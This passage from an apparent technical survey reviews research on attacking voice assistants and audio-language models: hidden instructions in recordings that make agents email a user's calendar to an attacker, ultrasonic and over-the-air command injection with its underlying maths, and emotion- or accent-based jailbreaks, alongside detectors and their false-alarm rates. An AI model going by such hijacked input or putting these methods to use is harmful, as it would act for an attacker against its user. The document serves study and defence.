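Out of 100 attempts, about 63 led to the tool calls, 61 of those had the right syntax, and 59 sent the calendar to the attacker's inbox. Ultravox-v5 scored 0.95 and Phi-4-Multimodal scored 0.83.

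Nearly all of Voxtral-Mini's losses occurred at the first stage. The planted text appeared in 89% of its replies, so the recording had usually taken control of the model. But the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, and in those cases it never made the second tool call. The request for confirmation can also alert the user, since someone who asked for a podcast summary and hears "Shall I email your calendar to this address?" has a good reason to say no.

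The experiment doesn't show how many people would refuse a request for confirmation, because nobody was there to answer. It also relied on the model to make that request when the attacker already controlled the model. A developer could instead require confirmation in the software that runs the tools, which a recording cannot alter. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft responded to the findings by saying that developers can add safeguards in their applications. Mistral AI did not reply before the article was published.

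### Attacks on commercial agents

Chen and colleagues tested commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral with attacks that had already succeeded on an open model, selecting 50 for each behaviour. Two of the agents run versions of the same open models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. The third, Voxtral-Small, has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different, larger language model. The table shows how often the attacks also worked on the agents.

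| Behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot process audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a fraudulent link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Every attack in the table had already worked once, so an attacker starting from scratch would do somewhat worse. Links transferred least well to Voxtral-Small, probably because one wrong character makes an address useless, whereas a refusal can be worded in many ways.

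The 41% figure for tool misuse on Voxtral-Small is the most worrying. The researchers did not know how any of the agents formatted their instructions for tools, and they had computed these recordings using a different language model. A shared encoder was enough for many of the recordings to work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings still transfer poorly between unrelated model families.

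### Trying to catch the hidden instruction

Defences designed for typed prompt injection did little against AudioHijack. The researchers first added a warning to Voxtral-Mini's instructions, with examples of a normal reply and a hijacked one. For most behaviours, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points. The warning is part of the model's text input, so a recording computed to draw more of the model's attention than that text can override the warning too.

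The model was then asked to check its own reply against the user's request. This check caught 28% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of harmless clips. It caught almost none of the attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim it could not process the audio, because such replies look like ordinary failures.

Attacks are likely to be rare, so a false alarm rate of 4% would probably make most alarms false. If a service processed a million clips and 100 contained an attack, the self-check would catch 28 attacks and miss 72. It would also flag 4% of the 999,900 harmless clips, or about 40,000. Only about one alarm in 1,400 would be real, and staff or users who had to review the alarms would soon learn to dismiss them. For at least half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the check could flag no more than one in about 36,000 harmless clips.

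Two other detectors altered the audio to look for signs that the attack was fragile. One hid part of the recording and measured how much the model's predictions changed. When set to miss attacks and flag harmless clips at equal rates, it misclassified 21% to 36% of clips, depending on how much it hid. The other, WaveGuard, which was built for speech recognisers, distorted the recording and compared the results. It performed only slightly better than guessing, perhaps because the distortions left the echo-like changes largely intact.

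The most successful detector relied on the same mechanism as the attack. It was a simple classifier that compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the request. It caught 93% of the altered recordings, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half of the test clips contained attacks, a precision of 0.98 would mean false alarms on about 2% of harmless clips. The service with a million clips would then get 93 real alarms and about 19,000 false ones. This is much better than the self-check, but there are still too many false alarms to block flagged clips automatically without annoying users.

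The detector also became less reliable when the attack took it into account. It caught only 69% of the altered recordings and its precision fell to 0.90, while the attack lost little of its strength. Running the detector requires access to the model's internal weights for each reply, which developers who use a model through a commercial API usually don't have.

### Speaking at the same time as the user

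AudioHijack requires the weights of the target model or a closely related one. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) studies an attacker who has no access to the model and no recording for the user to upload. The attacker plays a spoken instruction near the device while the user is talking to it, and the microphone picks up both voices.

Liu and colleagues disguised synthetic speech in ten ways. Some moved it to frequencies above human hearing, some distorted it until it resembled noise, and others left it audible but hard for the user to follow, for example by using a foreign language. They also made the injected speech more prominent to the model and worded it to resemble a change of task. For the main tests, they combined the two voices in software, played the result to 11 models connected to simulated tools, and had another language model judge whether each model followed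 the attacker's instructions.

The attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average. Whispered instructions worked in only 6% of trials, compared with 72% for foreign speech and 82% for the most effective ultrasonic method. The average is much higher than the 1.3% and 15.8% that Zhang and colleagues found for spoken instructions in documents. The studies differ in their models, wording and scoring, but also in whether the user typed or spoke. In the document tests, the user typed, so the model could favour the user's text over the attacker's speech. It can't use that preference to tell them apart when the user also speaks.

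Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected instruction most often, in 69% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, in 27%. Flash-Lite's low rate is weak evidence that it is secure, because it completed only 42% of users' requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that often fails to carry out spoken requests will also fail to carry out some of an attacker's.

Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they pick up more of the hidden speech. However, their own results suggest that a model can understand speech well and still be less vulnerable. Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 94% of requests without an attack, about as many as Gemini 3 Pro, but followed the attacker in only 45% of trials.

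The attacks also reduced the share of user requests completed correctly across the 11 models from 76% to 25%. A user who asks for the weather and gets no answer may suspect that something is wrong, even without hearing a second voice.

To test whether people notice the attacks, the researchers played them to 20 volunteers from their own laboratory who were using a Doubao AI smartphone, a commercial device whose assistant can operate apps. The volunteers seldom noticed the ultrasonic instructions, which the phone carried out about 60% of the time. They often noticed distorted speech. With dialects and foreign languages, they tended to hear a voice without understanding what it said. In a separate demonstration, an injected command made the phone text the user's live location to the attacker. The study shows that such an attack can work on a real product, but not how often it would succeed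 in everyday use, because the volunteers were aged 20 to 40 and the ultrasonic attacks required specialised equipment.

The researchers' proposed defence, Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification, splits the incoming sound into separate voices and blocks the request if a sufficiently loud second voice belongs to a different speaker and says something meaningful. It reduced the ten methods' average success rate from 49% to 14%, and worked better than adding warnings to the model's instructions. However, the most effective ultrasonic method still succeeded 34% of the time, and foreign speech 29%.

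How often the defence raises false alarms depends heavily on where the user is. Liu and colleagues mixed 200 harmless instructions with background noise from each of six places. The defence wrongly flagged no more than 1.5% of them in a station, a street, a bus or a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room with several people talking. It has no stored sample of the user's voice, so it can mistake a colleague's conversation for an injected command. They suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases, which would interrupt about one request in three in that meeting room. They did not test an attacker who replays or clones the user's own voice, which could defeat the comparison between speakers.

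## Attacks through loudspeakers, microphones and inaudible frequencies

An attacker who plays a sound near somebody's phone doesn't need the owner to upload anything, but the room changes the sound before it reaches the phone.

### From the loudspeaker to the model

Suppose someone in a café plays a doctored clip towards a stranger's phone. The loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies well and others barely at all. The sound reaches the microphone directly and also bounces off the table, window and ceiling, and these slightly delayed copies strengthen some frequencies and cancel others. The coffee machine adds noise. Each time the distance from the loudspeaker doubles, the direct sound drops by about 6 dB, while the noise around the phone stays the same. The microphone also picks up some frequencies better than others, and the phone's software may suppress noise, cancel echoes and compress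 the audio before sending it to a server.

Speech remains recognisable through most of this distortion because people and machines can identify a word from part of its sound. An adversarial perturbation is more fragile because it depends on thousands of tiny changes combining correctly. A sound meant to trigger a backdoor in a real room must also work despite this distortion.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AudioJailbreak*, measured how much less effective an adversarial perturbation becomes when it is played through a loudspeaker. In the attack, a third party plays a sound just after the user finishes a question, to make the model answer with a fixed, rude refusal. The sounds worked nearly every time on the open model Qwen-Audio when sent as files, but never when a smart speaker played them to an iPhone 15 Plus a metre away, even though the researchers had set no limit on the size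 of the perturbation.

### Computing a sound for many rooms

An attacker can't know exactly what a room will do to a sound, but can simulate many rooms and look for a change that works in most of them:

minimise (1/*n*) Σₖ *L*(*M*(*h*ₖ(*x* + *d*)), *t*).

Each *h*ₖ simulates one way the sound could change between the loudspeaker and the model, which may include the echo of a tiled kitchen or the noise of a street. The calculation is the same as for a universal perturbation, except that it averages over these simulated changes as well as, or instead of, recordings.

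When Chen, Song and colleagues included simulated echoes, the attack's success rate on Qwen-Audio rose from 0% to 100% with the user's and attacker's loudspeakers on opposite sides of the phone, and to 70% with both on the same side. On the stricter of their two success measures, the average across eight open models still fell with distance, from 78% at one metre to 60% at two and 37% at three.

These over-the-air tests used a version of the attack with an audible spoken instruction, so people in the room could have heard it. The researchers also developed disguises, such as music and sound effects, but tested those as audio files.

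In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, presented in March 2026, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland examine noise that contains no spoken instruction. They used the weights of Qwen2-Audio to compute short noises that would make the model write "Hey Qwen", alone or followed by a command to delete calendar events or send money. When the noises were given to the model as audio files, they produced all three outputs every time.

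The researchers then played noise from an HP Chromebook, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Noise computed without simulated conditions failed completely. Allowing for shifts in timing and for background noise did not help, but when they also allowed for lost frequencies, the success rate rose to 100%.

That figure comes from ten replies generated with different random seeds, so it shows that the model responded consistently but is weak evidence of how often a new noise would work in a different room. The researchers do not report the distance between the laptop and the phone. The model received the noise alone, with no user speaking, and had no calendar or bank account to control.

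A second attack was meant only to make the model useless. It added noise computed to push the audio encoder's features away from those of the clean speech, whatever the words. In tests on 2,000 clips sent as files, the model's transcripts differed from its transcripts of clean speech by about 55 words in every 100, compared with 21 for random noise of similar size. With a loudness limit ten times tighter, the gap narrowed to 28 against 21.

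The researchers repeated this attack over the air with 25 clips. They measured perplexity, which is 1 when a model is certain of every word it writes and rises with its uncertainty. Perplexity averaged 14 with the computed noise, 3 with random noise and 1 with no added noise. They gave examples of garbled transcripts but no over-the-air error rate, so it is unclear how much the attack worsens transcription in practice.

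Sadasivan and colleagues also tested the wake-phrase noise against processing they had not planned for. The table compares the original file with the version played aloud and recorded across the room.

| Processing | Original file | Recording made over the air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
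| Neural compression, across five settings | 0–50% | 0% |

The recorded attack was easier to disrupt than the original file, perhaps because playback and recording had left it little margin for error. Ordinary phone software might therefore stop some attacks by accident. The researchers expect that an attacker who knew about this processing could include it in the simulation, which they had already seen work for shifts in timing.

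### Ultrasound that turns into speech

Both of these attacks require the model's weights. An attacker without them can exploit a flaw in the microphone to send the model ordinary speech in a form people can't hear.

An ideal microphone produces a voltage exactly proportional to the sound pressure. A real one deviates slightly, and a good approximation adds a squared term:

output = *A* · *s*(*t*) + *B* · *s*(*t*)².

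Let *m*(*t*) be a spoken command. The attacker uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency *f*, much as an AM radio station does with a radio wave:

*s*(*t*) = (1 + *m*(*t*)) cos(2π*ft*).

All of this signal's energy lies above the range of human hearing. But squaring a cosine gives ½ + ½cos(4π*ft*), so the squared term contains a part that no longer oscillates at an ultrasonic frequency. The device's filter removes everything ultrasonic and leaves

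(*B*/2) · (1 + 2*m*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)²).

The middle term is the command, now at normal speech frequencies. The constant makes no sound, and the last term is distortion. The filter can't prevent the conversion to speech frequencies, because it happens before the signal reaches the filter.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used this effect on 16 devices and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. They made an iPhone start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated an Audi's navigation system. The attack worked on nearly every device, but its range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres depending on the hardware. Background noise also made it less reliable. An Apple Watch 20 centimetres away recognised "Turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, but only 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise.

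Song and Mittal reported a similar attack in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), which succeeded 100% of the time on an Android phone at three metres and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo at two metres.

Playing ultrasound louder extends an attack's range, but loudspeakers and air distort strong ultrasound, making some of the command audible near the attacker. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) lists this leakage as an open problem and describes a partial solution, an array of speakers that reached 7.6 metres. Such arrays are conspicuous, and a version with 61 speakers needed mains power.

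In *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, Ning, He and colleagues (2025) fitted the equipment into a travel bag. A 3D-printed structure in front of 12 small speakers blocks audible leakage and concentrates the ultrasound. On 12 devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot, the attack succeeded 76% of the time at an average of 8.85 metres. The same speakers without the structure reached 2.7 metres. When the target walked briskly with a phone in a pocket, at least half the attempts succeeded at up to about four metres.

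Ultrasound can also travel through furniture. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, attached a transmitter to the underside of a table and attacked six phones, including a Samsung Galaxy S24 and a Huawei Mate X6. The median success rate for waking the assistant was at least 89.8%. Objects on the table blocked ultrasound sent through the air but had little effect on ultrasound sent through the tabletop. Half the commands still worked at a distance of 1.1 to 1.6 metres, depending on the material.

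### Does ultrasound work on audio-language models?

Most of this research concerns older assistants such as Siri and Alexa. In principle, the attacks should work about as well on newer models, because the microphone turns the ultrasound into speech before any model receives it.

The few tests on audio-language models, including Liu, Li and colleagues' ultrasonic attacks on the Doubao phone, support this. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) got results with an ordinary loudspeaker instead of ultrasonic equipment. They used frequencies between 17 and 22 kHz, near the top of the audible range, and adjusted the signal in advance for distortion from typical microphones and rooms.

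Researchers delivered 50 jailbreaks to two end-to-end models through an iPhone 14 Pro a metre from the loudspeaker. On a scale where 1 means that the model complied with every request, GLM-4-Voice scored 0.98 and Qwen-Omni-Turbo 0.58. These scores reflect the wording of the jailbreaks as well as the hidden channel. A speech recogniser's word error rate is a better measure of the channel alone, and it was only 2% to 4%, even with background noise of 50 to 60 dB. The channel could therefore carry a prompt injection as easily as a jailbreak, although the researchers did not test whether a hidden command would make a model use tools.

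The tests at longer distances and on other devices used a cascaded setup in which Grok-4 received a transcript. Grok-4's score barely changed between one metre (0.78) and four (0.76), and was 0.68 when a Redmi Note 12 replaced the iPhone. The transcripts were similar at four metres, which suggests that an end-to-end model would also receive intelligible speech, but the study did not test this.

The researchers also asked 32 people to distinguish background sound containing a hidden jailbreak from the same sound without one. Participants were right 48% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. But they were aged 21 to 63, and people hear these frequencies less well as they age. Zhang, Yan and colleagues had avoided the range from 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it. The method that needs the least equipment may therefore be the easiest for children to notice.

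None of these studies played ultrasound to a phone running GPT-Live or Gemini Live, so they don't show how those products' safeguards would respond.

### An outage from a signal below hearing

In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from working by adding the same signal to every test recording. The signal is between 5 and 20 Hz, below the usual limit of human hearing, and switches on and off on a schedule based on how one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, divides its attention over recordings. The researchers tested the signal on that model and five others, including GPT-audio-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

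Each model's accuracy fell by 11 to 15 percentage points on a set of 300 questions about speech, music and other sounds. Accuracy fell most on the speech questions, by an average of 21.5 points. On an emotion recognition test, StepAudio2 Mini's accuracy fell from 75% to 8%, the largest drop in the study. GPT-audio-mini's accuracy on the same test fell from only 9% to zero.

A user may get no warning that an answer is wrong, because the model can remain almost as confident as before. In the emotion test, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.82 to 0.02, while the probability of the answer the model gave fell only from 0.82 to 0.78.

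The specially designed signal was not clearly more disruptive than ordinary noise. Random noise with the same energy lowered StepAudio2 Mini's score on the emotion test to 12%. On the 300 questions, the differences between the signal and four kinds of ordinary noise were not statistically significant. The argument that the signal is a new threat therefore depends on people not noticing it.

In a listening test with 112 students, the altered recordings scored 1.33 on a seven-point scale of audible noise, close to the 1.17 for clean recordings. But the students used ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, which reproduce the attack's low frequencies poorly, and much of the signal may therefore never have reached their ears. An attacker would need a sound source that reproduces these frequencies, and it might make other noises or rattle the windows.

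Zhang, Wang and colleagues simulated the signal's reception by adding it to the files, rather than playing it through the air to a microphone. They cite experiments in which specialised rotary sources sent such low frequencies as far as 3.8 kilometres and phone microphones detected them, though weakly and with distortion. Those experiments show that the signal could reach a microphone, but it might be too weak for the attack to work.

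The added signal may also have been unrealistically strong. Its average strength was 4, while audio software commonly stores recordings on a scale from −1 to 1. If the researchers used that scale, the signal was several times larger than a normal recording can hold, and a real microphone circuit would probably have overloaded.

When their defence detects unusual low-frequency energy, it asks the user to repeat the request. With a clean second recording, average accuracy rose from 28.5% to 46.1%. The gain was smaller when the interference continued, as it would if the attacker left the source running.

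### Are filters and distance enough protection?

Manufacturers could filter out frequencies that speech doesn't use. This is a reasonable first step against signals below 20 Hz, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues found it less effective than asking the user to repeat the request. For ultrasound, a filter after the microphone comes too late to stop the attack and can remove evidence of it. One detection method compares the recovered speech with leftover high-frequency energy. Ling and colleagues found such energy in recordings from the Redmi Note 12, but not in those from the iPhone 14 Pro or a commercial microphone, whose filters had removed it.

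Better microphones could prevent these attacks, and Zhang, Yan and colleagues called for hardware changes in 2017, but the Galaxy S24, released in 2024, was still vulnerable. New microphones would also not protect phones already in use. Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose a defence in which an existing phone's speaker plays an ultrasonic signal that garbles hidden commands as the microphone converts them. It blocked more than 98% of attacks from three systems at half a metre and left normal commands unaffected. They varied the attacks' frequency and timing, but did not report a test against signals redesigned to overcome the defence.

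A better objection is that distance limits these attacks. Walls and windows weaken ultrasound so much that Ning and colleagues list them as an unsolved problem, and computed noise was half as effective at three metres as at one. An attacker has to be in the room, hide equipment there or have a clear path to the device, whereas a doctored podcast can reach thousands of people without any of that. Hiding ultrasound in a popular video could in theory give an inaudible attack the same reach, but common audio compression discards much of the highest-frequency sound.

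An attacker can easily get close enough in a café, waiting room or train carriage, where strangers sit within a few metres of each other for an hour. One loudspeaker can reach every device around it, and the attacker doesn't need to know whose they are. Attacks on older assistants usually had to begin with a wake phrase, sometimes in an imitation of the owner's voice. A full-duplex model is already listening during a conversation, so a hidden command could skip the wake phrase. However, the owner is also more likely to be paying attention then, and may notice the assistant responding to a command they didn't hear.

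## How tone, accent and emotion change what a model will do

A voice assistant that refuses a harmful request made calmly may answer it when the user sounds frightened, so an attacker may not need a computed perturbation or an ultrasonic loudspeaker. A filter that checks only the transcript can't tell the two requests apart because the words are the same.

### Why the voice can matter

Developers mostly use typed examples to teach models to refuse harmful requests. An end-to-end model may not apply that training reliably to speech, because a spoken request reaches the language model in a different form. *StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared how three open models represent harmful and harmless requests internally. The two groups were somewhat separate when the requests were typed, but often overlapped when the requests were spoken.

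*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traced speaking style through four open models and found it strongly represented in the later layers of the audio encoder. Much of that information was lost before the output. The voice can still influence an answer, but how much depends on the model. Attackers can also use emotion or accent to trigger a backdoor, according to the review *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026).

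### The same request in six emotions

In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (October 2025), Feng, Liu and colleagues tested how a speaker's emotion affects ten models. They used a speech synthesiser to read each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, in a neutral voice and in five emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. Each emotion came in three intensities, while the words and the speaker stayed the same.

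At least three people checked every recording, after passing a test of how well they recognised emotions. The researchers kept a recording only if all the checkers agreed on its emotion and intensity, and otherwise made it again. The final set had 8,320 recordings. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether the models' answers were harmful.

The speaker's emotion changed the rate of harmful answers by up to 12.5 percentage points on SALMONN-7B, but by a quarter of a point on Qwen2.5-Omni. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate ranged from 2.8% to 4.8% across emotions. The most dangerous emotion varied by model, and two models gave harmful answers most often when the voice was neutral.

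Feng and colleagues conclude that moderate emotion is often riskier than strong emotion. They compared intensities using only the emotion that had worked best on each model. Moderate intensity was the riskiest for five models, strong for two and mild for two, with a tie on the tenth. Some differences were small. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful answers to 6.2% of requests spoken with moderate disgust and 5.0% of those spoken with strong disgust, a difference of six requests out of 520.

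The study is good evidence that emotional intensity can matter, but not that moderate emotion is generally the most dangerous. The three largest effects of intensity don't fit that conclusion. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 17% of very angry requests and to less than 4% of the others, and two versions of SALMONN were safest at moderate intensity.

### Accent and language

*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) translated the AdvBench requests into five languages and tested five open models. On average, the attack succeeded for 12% of German requests when they were spoken and 4% when they were typed. In English, the rate was about 2% whether the requests were spoken or typed.

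The researchers also tested accented English with two kinds of synthetic voice. Voices trained on accented English, such as Kenyan or Singaporean English, succeeded 2.5% of the time, about the same as an American voice. Voices trained on another language, such as Japanese or Portuguese, and made to read English succeeded 11.4% of the time. These voices may sound more like a machine mispronouncing English than a person speaking it with an accent.

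Success rates were highest when reverberation was added. With one type of reverberation, the average success rate rose from 2% to 18% for American English and from 3% to 35% for the voices trained on accented English. Accent therefore seems to have had little effect by itself but to have made the reverberation more effective.

Recordings of real people also give little support for a large accent effect. For *RedVox* (2026), Savoldi, Papi and colleagues collected harmful and stereotyped requests from 52 researchers in five languages and tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all tests, the models gave harmful answers 5% of the time in English and 10% in the other languages. But the difference between native and non-native English speakers was negligible or not statistically significant on five of the eight models. It was largest on GPT-realtime-2,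 which misunderstood non-native speakers more often and gave them harmless but irrelevant answers. The sample was too small to rule out modest effects.

### Choosing a voice for each request

Li and colleagues used synthetic voices and varied the speaker's age and gender as well as emotion. On average, the four open models they tested gave harmful answers to elderly voices 13 percentage points more often than to children's voices, and to men's voices eight points more often than to women's. With real voices, Savoldi and colleagues found no systematic difference between men and women.

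The full StyleBreak attack rewords a request in emotional language and turns it into speech with one of 70 combinations of emotion, age and gender. A small neural network, trained on earlier attempts, selects the combination for each request. The table shows how the success rate, with three attempts per request, changed as the researchers added each part of the attack.

| Version of the attack | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
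|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, spoken | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Emotional rewording | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Rewording and a random voice | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% |
| Rewording and a selected voice | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% |

On Qwen2-Audio, a random voice added two points and selecting the voice added another 13. On MERaLiON, a random voice added 15 points and selecting the voice added only three more. Reporting a single figure for the whole attack would obscure this difference and wrongly attribute gains from the new wording to the voice.

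### Harmful requests in spoken stories

*Now You Hear Me*, from January 2026, combined a persuasive voice with persuasive text. The researchers put harmful requests into stories and had a synthetic voice read the stories in five styles based on persuasion research, such as authoritative or friendly.

The study's best-known result, a success rate of 98.26% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, came from a different procedure. A language model refined each request over 30 rounds, much as Kang and colleagues had done, and the researchers kept the most successful speaking style from each round. With an ordinary synthetic voice, the same procedure succeeded 89.61% of the time, so the speaking style added about nine percentage points.

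*Now You Hear Me* reports that 86% of the stories succeeded on Gemini 2.0 Flash when typed and 89% when spoken in the best of the five styles. GPT-4o Realtime was harder to attack, and style mattered more. There, 44% of the stories succeeded when typed, 48% in a neutral voice and 58% in the best style.

Without a story or repeated rewording, tone made almost no difference. An urgent voice raised the success rate from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, about four more requests out of 300, and from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime, about two more. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the wording.

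### Newer models

Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from December 2024 and is several generations behind Google's current models. Newer models seem to handle plain spoken requests fairly well. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of harmful requests typed in English and 92.1% of requests in clear speech. In the *RedVox* tests, GPT-realtime-2 gave harmful answers 1.1% of the time.

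Jailbreaks remain a problem. Gemini 3 Flash refused only 17% of typed English jailbreaks, even though it identified 78% of them as unsafe when asked to classify them. Neither study compared a flat reading of a jailbreak with a persuasive one, so they don't show whether a persuasive tone still makes jailbreaks more likely to succeed.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which models ignore a voice that should change their answer. For example, a model can tell an adult how to use a power drill, but should refer a child to an adult. GPT-4o-Audio answered children directly every time. Gemini 3 Flash took the child's voice into account in 49% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 40%. When an angry speaker asked about a dangerous tool, Flash took the voice into account in only 20% of cases and Pro in 16%.

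The researchers had told the models that the speaker's voice might matter, and the leading models could usually identify the cue when asked directly. Text models that received the cue in writing scored at best 92.5% for the child and 88.8% for the angry speaker. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) likewise found that Qwen2.5-Omni's safety behaviour did not measurably change with the speaker's apparent age. Developers therefore can't solve the jailbreak problem by training models to ignore the voice altogether, because that would make this second problem worse.

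### Would more tries have worked as well?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating a request can eventually get past a refusal. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *N* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

When *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 6% after six tries and 63% after 100. An attacker who tries many voices benefits from this repetition even if the voices have no effect.

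Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, randomly altered the speed, pitch, volume and background sounds of 159 spoken requests, up to 7,200 times each. At least one version jailbroke GPT-4o Realtime for 71% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 59%. But across their experiments with text, images and sound, a prompt that had succeeded once worked again only about 20% of the time.

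Hughes and colleagues also compared this method with repeating the original recording. After 500 tries, the altered recordings had succeeded for about three times as many requests on GPT-4o and nearly five times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers attribute this improvement to the variety of the alterations rather than to any particular sound.

In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (July 2026), Qian and Li tested Qwen2-Audio on 95 harmful requests, each read in five ways by the same synthetic voice. The model gave harmful answers to 4 requests in the neutral voice, 38 in a panicked voice, 35 in an angry one, 32 in fast speech and 28 in a whisper. They gave the model each recording only once, so extra tries can't explain these differences.

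The evidence on GPT-4o is weaker. At least one of six deliveries succeeded for 15.8% of the requests, compared with 2.1% for a single neutral recording. By the formula above, six independent tries with a 2.1% success rate could produce at least one success for up to 12% of requests, so repetition might account for most of the difference.

### Misheard words and synthetic voices

A speaker's voice can also change how well a model understands a request. In the emotion study, SALMONN-7B failed to refuse 91% of angry requests, more than for any other emotion, but gave harmful answers to only 22% of them. Many of its other replies may have been irrelevant. In *Now You Hear Me*, Qwen2.5-Omni refused in only 13% of the spoken attacks that failed. In most of the other failures, it stopped early or repeated itself.

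Savoldi and colleagues call a response "safe by accident" when it is harmless because the model misunderstood the request. GPT-realtime-2's responses were safe by accident 9.9% of the time. Counting these as refusals would make the model seem better at recognising harmful requests than it is.

The speech synthesiser may matter too. Qian and Li found that Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 37% of angry requests, while Feng and colleagues found about 1%. The studies also used different scoring rules and sets of requests, so any of these differences could contribute to the gap. Running both sets of recordings through the model and scoring the answers the same way would help explain the gap.

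Tests with human speakers are still small. Qian and Li had three people each read 20 requests in a panicked voice, and Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 25 of the 60 recordings. Qian and Li don't report results for the same people speaking neutrally. In *Now You Hear Me*, an authoritative human voice succeeded on two more requests out of 20 than a plain one, on both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

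There is also some evidence that tone changes refusal itself. Qian and Li measured a pattern of activity in Qwen2-Audio that is associated with refusing, and found values of 0.42 for neutral speech and −0.31 for panicked speech. They consider this finding exploratory, and suggest that the model's safety training may have included little emotional speech or that the model may treat distress as an emergency. Their attacks succeeded for 10 of 15 requests about self-harm but only 4 of 14 involving hate speech, which is consistent with the second explanation.

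Some voices might also make a model less likely to refuse any request, harmful or harmless. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested harmless requests that sound harmful and found that Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them when they were spoken in a male voice and 41.8% when they were spoken in a female voice. A researcher who compares voices only on harmful requests could mistake a general drop in refusals for a specific failure to recognise harm.

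### What an experiment needs to hold constant

To measure the effect of tone, researchers need to keep the words, speaker and volume the same and give every voice the same number of tries. The baseline should be neutral speech rather than typed text, which differs in more than tone. Savoldi and colleagues found that attaching silence or background noise to a typed request raised the share of harmful or borderline answers by up to 20 percentage points on the open model Voxtral.

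The model under test should also transcribe each recording, so that researchers can identify requests it misheard. A separate speech recogniser can show that a recording is intelligible, but not that the tested model understood it. The scoring has to distinguish harmful answers from refusals, irrelevant replies and broken output.

The experiment needs more than one synthesiser, and recordings of the same people speaking both neutrally and emotionally, to rule out an effect caused by synthetic speech. It should also include harmless requests in the same voices to check whether the model's refusals change in general. Finding out which part of a voice matters would take further tests that vary one feature at a time. The panicked voice in Qian and Li's study was higher, faster and more variable in pitch than the neutral one, so any of those differences could have affected the answers.

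## Attacks that depend on timing and on long conversations

Each test of tone and accent gave a model one complete request and scored its complete answer. In a real conversation, people interrupt, change their minds and return to a subject ten minutes later. An attacker can do the same, and has more chances to interrupt a full-duplex model because it keeps listening while it speaks.

### Two streams of sound at once

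Moshi, an open full-duplex model from 2024, divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds. In each frame, an encoder turns the microphone's sound into a few audio tokens, and the model generates tokens for its own voice. If *u*ₜ stands for the user's tokens in frame *t* and *a*ₜ for the model's, the model draws its next sound from

*p*(*a*ₜ | *u*₁, …, *u*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁).

The next 80 milliseconds of speech therefore depend on everything the user has said so far, including words spoken over the model, and on everything the model has already said. While listening, the model generates tokens for silence, and it stops talking by switching to them. Some models have special tokens for this switch. BayLing-Duplex has one for staying silent and one for speaking, according to *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026). *DuplexAct* is a benchmark of conversational skill that tests 14 full-duplex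 models on decisions such as whether to stop when interrupted, but it does not measure resistance to attack.

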